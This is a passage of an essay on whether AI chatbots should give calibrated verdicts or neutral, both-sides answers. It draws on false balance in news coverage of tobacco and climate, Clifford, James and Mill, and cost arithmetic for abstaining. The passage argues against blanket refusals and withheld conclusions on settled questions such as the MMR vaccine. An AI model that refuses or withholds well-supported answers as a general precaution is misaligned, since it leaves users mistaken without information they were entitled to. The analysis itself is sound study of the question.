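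Withholding a conclusion works differently, because it leaves an existing belief alone. In August 2017 the former British chancellor Nigel Lawson told *Today* that official figures showed average world temperatures had "slightly declined". He also said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had confirmed that extreme weather had not increased in ten years. The presenter did not challenge these false claims, according to BBC News' *BBC climate change interview breached broadcasting standards*. A listener who already thought the world had stopped warming heard nothing to suggest otherwise. A chatbot that withholds a conclusion is less harmful, since it adds no false claims, but it does as little to correct someone who is already wrong.

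No summary has room for every view, so its writer must also decide which positions deserve a place. Jones raised this with Helen Boaden, then the director of BBC News, using the example of stomach ulcers. He suggested that news organisations should have given the Australian researchers a hearing but should ignore anyone who blamed ulcers on demonic possession. Boaden answered that when reporting on HIV in Africa, it had been quite legitimate to mention that some people there blamed witchcraft, because the belief was part of the story.

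They were talking about different lists. Boaden's told the audience what people believed, whereas a patient with an ulcer wants to know what might be causing it. In 1983, an editor would have had to judge the evidence for an unpopular idea to put bacteria on the patient's list and keep demons off. Neutrality was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. Jones admitted that the choice is easy with hindsight. Wrongly omitting a position is also harder to catch than a wrong verdict, because readers can't argue with a position nobody mentioned.

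The choice is even harder when someone is working to make a weak position look respectable. If reporters or chatbots present both sides of every disputed question, anyone who can create a dispute can get their position presented.

### The tobacco industry's campaign of doubt

Cigarette companies did this, and their own papers describe the plan. Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies responded in 1954 by setting up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm. Hill had convinced them to support science rather than shun it, because research could be a source of doubt.

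The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described the campaign in their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, and the LitCharts study guide to the book reproduces some of its main passages. The committee paid for research that might weaken the evidence linking smoking to cancer, and sent pamphlets to doctors, journalists and politicians. One question in the pamphlets was why cities with similar smoking rates could have very different rates of lung cancer. Scientists knew this was because many other things also affect lung cancer, but most people who received the pamphlets did not. The question contained nothing false, but like the equal-sided summary about the MMR vaccine, it misled people by leaving out the facts they needed to judge its importance.

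The industry also persuaded the press that responsible journalists had a duty to present "both sides". The Fairness Doctrine, a federal rule for broadcasters, already required balance on controversial issues. Oreskes and Conway conclude that journalists took balance to mean giving "equal weight to both sides, rather than giving accurate weight".

In an unusually frank 1969 document, someone at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson proposed adding text about smoking and health to its advertisements. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* transcribes it. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, calling it "the best means of competing with the 'body of fact'" that linked smoking with disease in the public's mind. Doubt was also a way of "establishing a controversy", which would give the company an opportunity to put across what the author called the real facts. The plan needed only a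 public argument to get the company heard, not proof that cigarettes were safe.

The author may have believed this. A companion document calls the link with lung cancer a "false conviction". But the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, had written a memo in July 1963 that, according to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, indicates that top industry executives already knew about the dangers.

According to the UCSF Library, which now holds these papers, outsiders saw none of them until a whistleblower leaked thousands of pages in 1994. A reporter in 1969 could see scientists on both sides but had no way of knowing who had arranged it. The reporter could still have asked how good each side's evidence was without knowing anyone's motives.

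Asking about evidence is not a complete defence, because a rich company can add to the evidence. In 1981 the American Cancer Society and the American Lung Association together spent just under $300,000 on research, while the tobacco industry spent $6.3 million, according to book extracts collected by Eliason. A system that weighed evidence by counting studies would be easy to mislead. Companies can also target expert committees. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* describes how Philip Morris argued that industry scientists should be included because all stakeholders should be involved. The committee invited the companies, and this made the industry and the health establishment look like two legitimate camps in need of a mediator. Still, creating evidence or winning over a committee takes more work than creating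 an argument.

The documents prove what the companies intended, but not how many smokers the balanced coverage misled. Nicotine is addictive and cigarette advertising was everywhere, so many people would have kept smoking whatever the newspapers printed. The best evidence that the strategy worked is indirect. The industry polled the public to guide its campaigns, and from the 1970s it repeated the approach for second-hand smoke, as the European Environment Agency describes. A chatbot instructed to present both sides of whatever public bodies dispute would be vulnerable to the same tactic. Since the CDC rewrote its web page in November 2025, that instruction would cover whether vaccines cause autism.

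### What newspapers did with climate change

Journalists adopted balance partly out of fairness and partly because most of them have neither the time nor the expertise to check a scientific claim. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) quotes earlier researchers who called balance "a surrogate for validity checks". This is close to the fallibility argument, in which people report both sides because they cannot be sure who is right.

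Boykoff and Boykoff took every sixth news story about global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, which gave them 636 out of 3,543. They compared the coverage with the conclusions of the IPCC. For the 340 stories that bore on whether humans were contributing to the warming, the results were these:

| How the story treated the human contribution | Share of 340 stories |
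|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to natural causes alone | 52.65% |
| Both sides, with emphasis on the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Both sides, with emphasis on doubts about it | 6.18% |
| Only the human contribution | 5.88% |

Boykoff and Boykoff thought the stories closest to the science were those that gave both sides but emphasised the human contribution to global warming. So they objected to most of the stories quoting sceptics as equals, not to newspapers quoting sceptics at all.

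In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution to global warming. From 1990 balanced coverage became dominant, as a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople became prominent in the news. Some of this was organised. A draft plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups, leaked in 1998, proposed recruiting scientists who shared the industry's views and training them in public relations. One of its proposed measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science, which is close to what Boykoff and Boykoff later counted as bias.

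The 53 percent figure needs two qualifications. Jones, who had no sympathy for climate sceptics, wrote in 2011 that there had been a genuine scientific debate about climate change two decades earlier. If so, some balanced stories from around 1990 were fair when they appeared, though that would not excuse stories from 2002. Boykoff and Boykoff also measured newspaper coverage, not its effect on readers. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), a post on the science reporter John Fleck's blog Inkstain, points to surveys in which the American public strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate, and argues that balance can't have distorted public understanding as much as Boykoff and Boykoff claimed. But in a British poll from early 2010 that Jones cites, fewer than half of those asked thought scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change. People can accept a conclusion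 and still think the experts are split over it, and balanced coverage would most directly encourage the second belief. None of these surveys shows what caused people's beliefs, which would take experiments on readers to establish.

Later newspaper coverage was rarely falsely balanced. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 by 17 newspaper sources in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two people coded each article independently. Of the 2,662 articles that bore on the causes of climate change, 90 percent represented the science accurately, about 6 percent (150 articles) were falsely balanced, and about 4 percent denied climate change or humans' main role in it. Accuracy was lowest in 2010, at 82 percent, soon after hackers published climate scientists' emails from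 the University of East Anglia. It varied much more between newspapers than between years. The *Toronto Star* was accurate 97 percent of the time and the *National Post*, also Canadian, 71 percent.

The earlier figure of 53 percent for false balance and the later figure of 6 percent aren't directly comparable, because McAllister and colleagues used different categories, covered different newspapers and included letters and opinion pieces. But the two American newspapers that appear in both studies had low rates in the later one, 6.9 percent for *The New York Times* and 3.9 percent for *The Washington Post*, so a large improvement is very likely. Many journalists stopped treating the question as open. One article that McAllister and colleagues offer as an example of accurate coverage reports a senator's plans for an emissions bill and takes human-caused warming for granted.

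This history supports both sides a little. For about a decade, leading newspapers misrepresented a settled question by giving balanced coverage to both sides of it, as critics of neutrality would expect. But the newspapers corrected this without giving up their commitment to fairness.

### How the BBC changed its rules

The BBC has a legal duty to be impartial, so it had to work out in writing what impartiality requires when the evidence favours one side. Its guidelines from around 2010 already asked for "due weight", and told staff that minority views need not get the same weight as the prevailing consensus. Jones's review found that practice fell short of these guidelines. He praised the science coverage as a whole, and researchers at Imperial College London found no significant factual errors in the output they analysed, but he criticised an "over-rigid" idea of impartiality. For example,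 after an inquiry into the East Anglia emails had cleared the scientists of dishonesty, the television programme *Newsnight* discussed the inquiry's report with a prominent climate change denier. He spoke first, last and longest, although the report had dismissed his claims.

Senior people at the BBC disagreed about the remedy. Ceri Thomas, the editor of *Today*, said that journalists naturally want to challenge orthodoxy, and that an orthodoxy that is right should be able to withstand its critics. Jana Bennett, a former head of science, thought viewers were so used to balance on the BBC that they might assume scientific viewpoints deserved equal weight. The Trust, which then oversaw the corporation, sided mostly with Jones and agreed that the BBC should not try to give opinion and evidence equal weight.

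The broadcasts took longer to change. In March 2014 Jones accused BBC News of "sticking two fingers up" at its management (Ponsford, 2014, *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’ says prof*). The same year the BBC upheld complaints that an earlier interview with Lawson on *Today* had given his views undue weight. After the 2017 interview, the broadcasting regulator Ofcom ruled that the programme had failed to tell listeners that his view ran against the weight of scientific opinion.

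In September 2018 the BBC's head of news sent journalists a four-page briefing, *Climate Change*, which Hickman (2018) published in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. The briefing concedes that "we get coverage of it wrong too often". Under the heading of false balance, it tells journalists that they do not need a "denier" to balance a debate, any more than they need someone to deny that Manchester United won 2-0 last Saturday, because "The referee has spoken." The comparison is catchy but flawed, because scientific conclusions, unlike football results, are open to revision. The rest of the briefing is more careful. It quotes the IPCC's "extremely likely", warns reporters against blaming climate change for a particular flood without proof, and allows sceptics to take part in debates about how fast the climate will change and what governments should do.

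The BBC's 2025 guidelines apply the principle to every subject. They define impartiality as "not taking sides", but allow judgements based on evidence and reject false equivalence as a way of achieving it. The next point of dispute is whether those instructions are consistent.

### Is weighting by evidence still neutral?

Defenders of neutrality can accept this history and say that it describes neutrality done badly. On their view, a neutral answer weights each position by its evidence, so giving equal space to positions with very unequal evidence was never neutral. Many people talk this way. The Science Media Centre (2026), a British organisation that puts journalists in touch with scientists, told a consultation that the BBC's specialist reporters help fight misinformation by being impartial and following the evidence, as though these were the same thing. If they are, the false-balance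 objection applies only to a distorted version of neutrality.

The rejoinder is that weighting two positions in proportion to their evidence already amounts to a verdict. Somebody has to judge how strong the evidence for each position is, and if they find that nearly all the good evidence is on one side, they have found which position the evidence supports. A verdict just states that finding, so leaving it unstated changes little. If the judgement is wrong, a weighted summary spreads the error to as many readers as a verdict would. Anyone who thinks fallibility rules out verdicts should therefore worry about weighting too.

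The rejoinder is right that the two kinds of answer differ little on a settled question, but two differences remain. First, a system can report other people's judgement without adopting it. "WHO says the virus is not airborne, and some specialists disagree" was true in April 2020 and stayed true after WHO turned out to be wrong. However, such a sentence depends on whose judgement the system chooses to report. Second, weighting differs from a verdict when the evidence is mixed. An answer about the minimum wage can give the median estimate across published studies, explain why Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez find larger job losses, and stop there. To give a verdict, the system would also have to decide how much evidence is enough, which the weights don't determine.

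Comparing the answers each side would give, without using the word "neutral", shows how much of the disagreement is verbal. A defender of proportionate weighting would give the parent asking about the MMR vaccine a summary weighted by evidence, and a critic of false balance could give the same summary but would add "no" at the start. That word matters to a parent who skims, and perhaps to one who resents instructions, but the dispute about it is small and practical. A writer for the International Documentary Association complains that the BBC's 2025 guidelines put impartiality above accuracy, a ranking that would make no difference if impartiality simply meant following the evidence.

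Proportionate weighting rules out an equal-sided answer about the MMR vaccine. It does not support a refusal either, since a refusal gives no weight to anything. A developer who wants either response on a settled question has to argue that the system cannot judge the evidence well enough even to describe it, or that describing it would do some other harm, such as driving away the parents who most need to hear it. An equal-sided answer about the origin of SARS-CoV-2 is easy to defend against the objection, because the balance it presents is roughly accurate.

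### When "false balance" becomes an excuse for taking sides

If weighting is a judgement, whoever does it has some power, and journalists have worried about how their colleagues might use it. In September 2016 Liz Spayd, then the public editor of *The New York Times*, answered readers who accused the paper of false balance in its coverage of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. She suspected that these critics really wanted reporters to apply their own moral and ideological judgements to the candidates.

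The research on climate coverage contains an example of the problem. Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 stories about what to do about global warming, and found that 78 percent gave roughly equal attention to a range of options, from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. They counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that the press had a false-balance problem but objects that the study runs together what the science says and what people ought to do. The objection is a good one. Whether to make emissions cuts mandatory depends on who would bear the costs and how much they should bear, and a newspaper that dropped the opponents of mandatory cuts in the name of accuracy would be taking a political side. (The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* goes much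 further and calls the study a case for censorship, but Boykoff and Boykoff name that group among the industry lobbyists who had influenced US climate policy.)

An accusation of false balance can also come too early. John Bridcut, who wrote an earlier report on impartiality for the BBC, told Jones that it is hard to know when a debate is over, and that as long as intelligent and articulate dissenters remain, they should be heard, though not for equal time. In 2020 an editor could have left the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory out of a story to avoid false balance, but the evidence would not have supported that decision. Some people at the BBC wanted to exempt science from a strict reading of the impartiality rules. Others, with whom Jones tended to agree, feared that opponents would then say the BBC had declared itself unwilling to accept criticism.

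False balance does happen, but readers can check whether people who invoke it apply the same standard when the evidence is awkward for their own side. An editor has good reason to keep vaccine sceptics out of a news story because the studies are against them, but that reason doesn't justify leaving economists who find job losses out of a story about the minimum wage, where the evidence is mixed.

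## The view that fallibility calls for calibrated, revisable verdicts

Defenders of neutrality and their critics agree that developers and models make mistakes, and each side uses that fact against the other's preferred kind of answer. On the third view, the fact cannot settle the dispute, because developers and models are fallible whichever kind of answer the system gives. To choose between a verdict and a neutral answer, a developer needs to know how likely each is to leave people mistaken, how much harm the mistake does and how long it lasts.

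People who hold this view conclude that an AI system should usually give a calibrated, revisable verdict. They accept the answer "the evidence does not decide between these" when it is true, but they object to giving it, or giving no answer, as a general precaution.

### Avoiding error and gaining truth

In "The Ethics of Belief" (1876), included in *The Scientific Basis of Morals, and Other Essays*, the British mathematician William Kingdon Clifford argues that it is wrong for anyone, anywhere, at any time, to hold a belief on too little evidence. He imagines a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship that is about to carry emigrants. An overhaul would be expensive, so the owner convinces himself that the ship will survive this voyage because it has survived so many others. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and thinks he would have been just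 as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will To Believe* (1897), replied that Clifford had treated two duties as one: believing what is true and avoiding belief in what is false. Somebody who believes nothing fulfils the second duty but fails at the first. James compared Clifford's advice to that of a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever so that nobody gets wounded. He also argued that leaving a question open is itself a choice to miss a truth rather than risk an error, and that this preference needs a defence like any other.

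James's point applies to the fallibility argument. A developer who counts the false things its system has said, but not the true things users failed to learn, will conclude that silence is safest.

Neither philosopher fits neatly into the debate about AI, however. Clifford's rule forbids believing on *insufficient* evidence, so it doesn't support refusing to give a verdict on the MMR vaccine, where the evidence is plentiful. He expected the objection that his rule would leave people doubting everything, and answered that well-founded principles only become clearer when people test them. He also thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, because acting is how they get more evidence. He would have objected to WHO's flat denial of airborne spread in March 2020, but not to a modest recommendation to open a window.

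James thought that most scientific questions don't need a quick answer, and that the wise course is to keep weighing the reasons on each side. He made an exception for choices that are "living", meaning that both options have some appeal to the person choosing, "forced", meaning that there is no third option, and momentous. Most people who ask where SARS-CoV-2 came from are not facing a forced choice, and they lose little by waiting. A parent with a vaccination appointment on Thursday is facing one, because staying undecided past the appointment leaves the child unvaccinated.

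Defenders of neutrality could also draw on James, who claimed the right to choose his own form of risk on a question where his own stake was large. A developer that sets one policy for millions of users chooses their risks for them. But users cannot choose their own risks without knowing how strong the evidence is, so James's argument is a reason to tell them and let them decide how strong it needs to be.

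Clifford also thought the greatest danger to society was people losing "the habit of testing things and inquiring into them", rather than the false beliefs themselves. He quoted Milton's remark that a man who believes a truth only because his pastor says so is a heretic in the truth. By that standard, a parent who trusts the MMR vaccine only because a chatbot said "no" is in a poor position even though the belief is correct. The remedy is to give the reasons along with the verdict. Clifford wanted readers to ask whether any witness is honest, was able to know, and judged well, and an unexplained "no" gives them almost no basis for answering these questions.

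### Mill on presuming and assuming

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the work usually cited for the claim that fallible people should be slow to declare a question closed. Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility, because they decide the matter for everybody else as well. He then considered the obvious objection that people would never act at all if they never acted on opinions that might be wrong. Governments, for example, levy taxes and wage wars on judgements that may be mistaken, and nobody concludes that they should stop.

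Mill thought fallible people could still act on their opinions, provided others were free to contradict them. He distinguished presuming an opinion true because, "with every opportunity for contesting it, it has not been refuted", from assuming it true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. He considered only the first reasonable. In his view, human judgement deserves trust only because people can correct it, and only while they keep the means of correcting it at hand.

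Facebook's 2021 rule against claims that Covid-19 was man-made was an assumption of the second kind, since it removed the posts in which people might have made their case. A chatbot that answers no, gives its evidence and says what would change its answer is presuming. Mill explicitly allowed people to feel as sure as they like, but he condemned settling a question for other people without letting them hear the other side. Defenders of neutrality can therefore use Mill to argue for including the best opposing case, but not for leaving out the conclusion, much as the Catholic Church, in his example, hears a devil's advocate before it declares anyone a saint.

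Mill sets a condition that AI systems may not meet. An opinion earns the presumption of truth by surviving real challenges, and most conversations with a chatbot are private. If an epidemiologist explains a flaw in a chatbot's reasoning, the chatbot may concede the point and then repeat the flawed reasoning to another user a minute later. A developer can rely on Mill only if users can do more than contest an answer, and their challenges reach someone who can change what the system tells everyone else.

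Mill's distinction matches the one between a mistake that people merely believe and one that has become entrenched. People who presume an opinion true can still discover that it is false, but assuming it true, in Mill's sense, prevents that discovery. This is why, on the third view, verdicts should be revisable as well as calibrated. Even a careful estimate of the evidence will sometimes be wrong, and the reader then depends on somebody being able to show the error.

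### Can suspending judgement be a mistake?

Whether suspending judgement is the only stance that cannot be wrong, as it may seem, depends on the content of the system's answer.

An AI that answers a question about vaccines with "the evidence does not decide" makes a claim that can be false, whereas one that only refuses to answer does not. A doctor who told a patient in 1996 that the cause of ulcers was still an open question would have been mistaken, just as a doctor who blamed stress would have been. "Experts disagree" can also be false, depending on how many experts disagree and about what.

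A refusal is also a decision, and it can be a bad one. If Clifford's shipowner had hired a surveyor who found rotten timbers but told the emigrants only that opinions differ about old ships, the surveyor would have believed and said nothing false. He would still have been wrong to withhold a conclusion that the passengers needed. A developer can likewise be wrong about which questions call for a refusal.

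Suspending judgement can also be a mistake, since anyone who does so on a settled question has claimed too little. The opposite mistake is to claim too much by giving a verdict on an open question. Neither is automatically worse, and comparing them takes some arithmetic.

### What a stated confidence costs

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, penalises both errors on one scale. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave to a claim and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it turned out false. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who was 95 percent sure of a claim scores 0.05², or 0.0025, if it was true and 0.95², or 0.9025, if it was false.

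Now suppose a system states many claims with probability *p*, and a share *r* of them are true. The true claims each cost (1 − *p*)² and the false ones each cost *p*², so the average cost is

*r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*² = *r* − 2*rp* + *p*².

An answer of 50/50 receives a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. This is the closest equivalent to a summary that gives both sides equal weight, if readers take such a summary to mean that the odds are even. The table compares 50/50 with two other levels of confidence, for one group of claims that are nearly always true and another that are true slightly more than half the time.

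| Confidence stated | Cost if 95% of the claims are true | Cost if 60% of the claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.3625 |
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The defenders of neutrality are right about the top right-hand figure. A system that is 95 percent confident about claims that are true 60 percent of the time does considerably worse than one that always gives even odds. Setting the formula equal to 0.25 shows that a verdict stated with a confidence above 50 percent beats even odds only if *r* is greater than (*p* + 0.5)/2. For a confidence of 95 percent that threshold is 0.725, so the system can be overconfident by more than twenty percentage points and still do better than one that always gives even odds.

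When a calibrated system states a confidence *p* equal to the true probability *r*, the average penalty falls to *r*(1 − *r*), which is never more than 0.25 and equals 0.25 only when the odds are even. Any other confidence adds (*p* − *r*)² to the penalty, so claiming too much and claiming too little by the same amount are penalized equally. Calibrated verdicts therefore never do worse than neutral answers on this measure, which is the mathematical basis of the third view.

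The advantage of calibrated answers over neutral ones depends on the question. On claims that are true 60 percent of the time, perfect calibration reduces the average squared error by only 0.01 compared with answering 50/50. On claims that are true 95 percent of the time, it reduces the error by 0.2025, about twenty times as much. Among the test cases, the choice hardly matters for the origin of SARS-CoV-2 but matters a great deal for the MMR vaccine.

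Someone who considers confident mistakes especially dangerous could object that squaring is too lenient. A common alternative is the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the system gave to the true answer, so a mistake made with complete certainty gets an infinite penalty. Under that rule, the break-even point for a 95 percent verdict rises from 0.725 to about 0.78. Calibrated answers still never do worse than 50/50, so the harsher penalty strengthens the case against overconfidence but barely changes the case for neutrality.

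Calibration alone, however, does not make a system useful. A system that gives a probability of 50 percent to every claim and also to its denial is perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of those statements are true, but it gives no information about which ones are true. The third view therefore also has to require that a system separate the questions on which the evidence is strong from those on which it is weak. The Brier score rewards this, because a system that can sort its claims into nearly certain and doubtful ones gets a lower, and therefore better, average score than one that gives them all the same middling confidence.

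### When to say nothing

A system can't always state a probability. Sometimes it must either answer or stay silent, and then the developer has to decide how confident the system must be to answer.

Let a right answer score 1 and a wrong answer score −*k*. Silence scores −*w*, because some readers who get no answer keep the mistaken belief they came with. If the system is right with probability *r*, an answer scores *r* − *k*(1 − *r*) on average. That is better than silence when

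*r* > (*k* − *w*)/(1 + *k*).

Suppose, using invented values, that a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, so *k* = 9, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −9. If silence is harmless and scores 0, the system should answer only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. If silence is harmful and scores −3, the threshold drops to 60 percent. An answer that is 80 percent likely to be right scores −1 on average, so the system should withhold it in the first case and give it in the second.

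Engineers have used a rule of this form for decades. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, should decline to sort one. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two categories. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for declining, the program should choose a category only when its probability is above 1 − *c*, which is 80 percent when *c* = 0.2. Chow's rule gives the same thresholds as the formula above once both use the same scale. Silence scores 1 + *w* less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + *k* less, so *c* is (1 + *w*)/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 9, *c* is 0.1 when silence has no penalty and 0.4 when its penalty is 3.

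On a yes-or-no question, one of the two answers is always at least 50 percent likely. A program for which *c* is 0.5 or more should therefore always answer. When the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, *c* reaches 0.5 once the penalty for silence is 4.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for declining to answer vary from case to case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of programs that can decline, describes handing difficult cases to a human expert. This works well in a hospital, because a doctor looks at every scan the program declines to read. When a chatbot declines to answer a parent, nobody takes over, so much of the variation in harm comes from what the parent does next. Declining does little harm if the parent then asks a doctor, but it may do a lot if the parent asks a Facebook group.

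Hendrickx and colleagues also separate two reasons for a program to decline to answer. The case may be ambiguous, meaning that the information the program has doesn't determine the answer, or novel, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data. The origin of SARS-CoV-2 resembles an ambiguous case. How the virus spread was closer to a novel one in March 2020, when studies of the new disease had barely begun. Public controversy is not a third reason, because people can disagree about a question that is both familiar and well answered, and their disagreement alone doesn't make a program more likely to be wrong.

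*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to language models. It attributes confident falsehoods partly to the way developers test their models. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In the terms used above, *k* and *w* are both zero, and so is the threshold for answering.

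Their remedy is to include a confidence target with each test question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. A target of 90 percent means a penalty of 9, which is the case worked out above with no penalty for silence. A tester can then vary the target and check whether the model's answers and errors change as they should. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Its practical advantage is that the model never has to state its confidence as a number, because testers can judge it by what it answers and what it declines.

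Giving "I don't know" a score of zero is sensible for obscure facts, because few people arrive with a firm false belief about a stranger's birthday. It is much less sensible for disputed questions, because the two sides disagree about whether silence is harmless. A developer who used these tests as a guide to controversial topics would accept the neutral side's assumption that it is, without noticing. A company that receives complaints about its wrong verdicts but none about its refusals will also come to treat silence as harmless, however much it harms users.

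No single pair of values for *k* and *w* will suit every question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They also acknowledge that sorting every response into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a simplification, and that people have many ways to convey partial confidence. This matters for the third view because a system that can say "probably, though two good studies disagree" seldom needs to choose between an unqualified answer and no answer. It also lets readers set the threshold themselves, and they know better than the developer how much a mistake would harm them.

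When the only choice is between a flat answer and silence, the harm done by silence matters most for questions in the middle. The settled "no" about the MMR vaccine meets a threshold of either 60 or 90 percent, while an answer that is only 55 percent likely to be right meets neither. Two sides with these thresholds will disagree about the questions in between. To resolve that disagreement, they would have to find out what happens to people who get no answer, since discussing fallibility in general won't settle it.

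### How long mistakes last

The arithmetic so far leaves out time, but the fear behind the fallibility argument is that a wrong verdict would last. Multiplying the share of readers who are mistaken by how long they stay mistaken would account for this.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a system's verdicts are wrong on 10 percent of questions, and balanced answers to the same questions leave 40 percent of readers wrong. Suppose also that every reader believes the verdict, that all mistakes are equally harmful, and that the harm grows in proportion to the time they last. If *T*ᵥ is how long a mistake lasts when it came from a verdict, and *T*ᵦ how long one lasts after a balanced answer, then balance does less harm only if

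0.10 × *T*ᵥ > 0.40 × *T*ᵦ.

Readers would have to keep a mistaken belief more than four times as long after a wrong verdict as after a balanced answer. If they typically keep it for two years after a balanced answer, they would have to keep it for more than eight after a wrong verdict.

People might well hold a mistaken belief four times as long if they hear it from a trusted source and hear it again each time they ask. The argument from entrenchment is therefore serious, but it depends on how much longer people hold such beliefs, which its defenders would have to estimate.

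The result depends little on the assumption that every reader believes the verdict. If only half of them believe it, that half is representative of all readers, and the rest carry on as they would have after a balanced answer, then right verdicts do half as much good and wrong ones half as much harm, so the factor is still four.

The result changes if mistaken readers are the hardest to persuade. If only a quarter of them accept a correct verdict, while everyone accepts a wrong one, correct verdicts leave 30 percent of readers mistaken. Since verdicts are correct on 90 percent of questions, this contributes 27 percentage points to the average across all questions. If those readers stay mistaken as long as they would have after a balanced answer, errors from wrong verdicts need to last only a little more than 1.3 times as long for balanced answers to do better. On these numbers, the case for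 neutrality would be strong. Anyone who relies on the factor of four is assuming that correct verdicts can change the minds of people who are wrong.

The factor also depends on how reliable the verdicts are. Under the original assumptions, if verdicts are wrong on 2 percent of questions instead of 10, their errors must last more than twenty times as long before balance does less harm. If they are wrong on 30 percent, their errors need to last only a third longer. A developer can therefore make verdicts compare better with balance by giving them only where the evidence is strong.

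Correcting mistakes faster can also improve the comparison. The harm is a rate multiplied by a length of time, so halving how long verdict errors last does as much good as halving their number. But the harm continues until the reader learns of the mistake, which may be long after the developer has changed the system's answer. Many people similarly went on blaming stress for ulcers long after researchers had corrected that view.

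### What defenders of neutrality can reply

As the example of the hundred doctors showed, one widely used system makes its mistakes all at once. Suppose a verdict has a 10 percent chance of misleading every reader and otherwise misleads none, while a neutral answer is certain to leave 10 percent of readers mistaken. Both leave the same share of readers mistaken on average, but cautious people care about the difference. A society in which everybody is wrong about a vaccine is probably in more than ten times as much trouble as one in which a tenth of the people are wrong, because nobody is left to notice the error. If harm grows with the square of the share who are mistaken, the verdict's expected harm is 0.1 × 1² = 0.1, ten times the neutral answer's 0.1² = 0.01.

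This argument from risk aversion is sound, but it shows only that a verdict has to do better than break even on average, not that neutral answers are safer in general. If harm is still the square of the share of readers left wrong, a neutral answer that leaves 40 percent wrong scores 0.16, which is worse than the verdict's 0.1. The two score the same when the neutral answer leaves about 32 percent wrong. A neutral answer that treats a settled question as open also reaches every user at once.

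Risk aversion gives some support to a verdict that is less than fully persuasive. Suppose again that the neutral answer leaves 40 percent of readers mistaken, and that a tentative verdict convinces half of all readers. If the verdict is right, 20 percent remain mistaken, and if it is wrong, 70 percent are. On average, 25 percent are mistaken, compared with 10 percent for a verdict that convinces everyone. But the squared harm is 0.085, lower than for either the fully persuasive verdict or the neutral answer. A cautious developer therefore has reason to want some readers to stay unconvinced, which is easier to achieve by stating a conclusion tentatively and giving the opposing evidence than by withholding it.

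A more difficult reply is that the developer checks its own calibration. All the calculations above use *r*, the rate at which the system's claims are true, but the developer has only its own estimate of *r*. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) similarly notes that Chow's rule gives the best decision only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports earlier findings that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are significantly wrong. The problem is worse for disputed questions. A tester can check a model's confidence about birthdays against a list of birthdays, but there is no list of correct answers about the minimum wage. Good calibration on the first kind of question may not carry over to the second.

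Doubt about calibration is a reason to state less confidence, and the size of the reduction can be calculated. Suppose a developer thinks its claims are true 95 percent of the time but admits an even chance that the real figure is 60 percent. Its best estimate is then 77.5 percent. Stating that figure gives an average Brier score of about 0.174, where lower is better, compared with 0.205 for stating 95 percent and 0.25 for stating 50 percent. Stating 95 percent would score worse than stating 50 percent only if the chance that the real figure is 60 percent were above 64 percent.

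Defenders of neutrality can answer that a developer who cannot judge its own reliability can't judge those chances either. They may prefer a rule that needs no estimate of *r*, such as never giving a verdict on anything the public disputes. Such a rule is easy to follow and for outsiders to check. But the system would then withhold the answer about the MMR vaccine along with all the others, and the tobacco companies showed how easily an interested party can start a public dispute. That loss would be acceptable if the developer's estimates carried almost no information, which is hard to believe for the vaccine question. Under Chow's rule, the developer only has to know that the probability is above the threshold, not whether it is 96 percent or 99, and outsiders can read the same studies. The defenders' reply is much stronger for questions near the threshold, where a modest error in the estimate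 can change whether the system gives a verdict. It shows that developers shouldn't be the only judges of their own calibration, and that they should be slower to give verdicts where nobody else can check.

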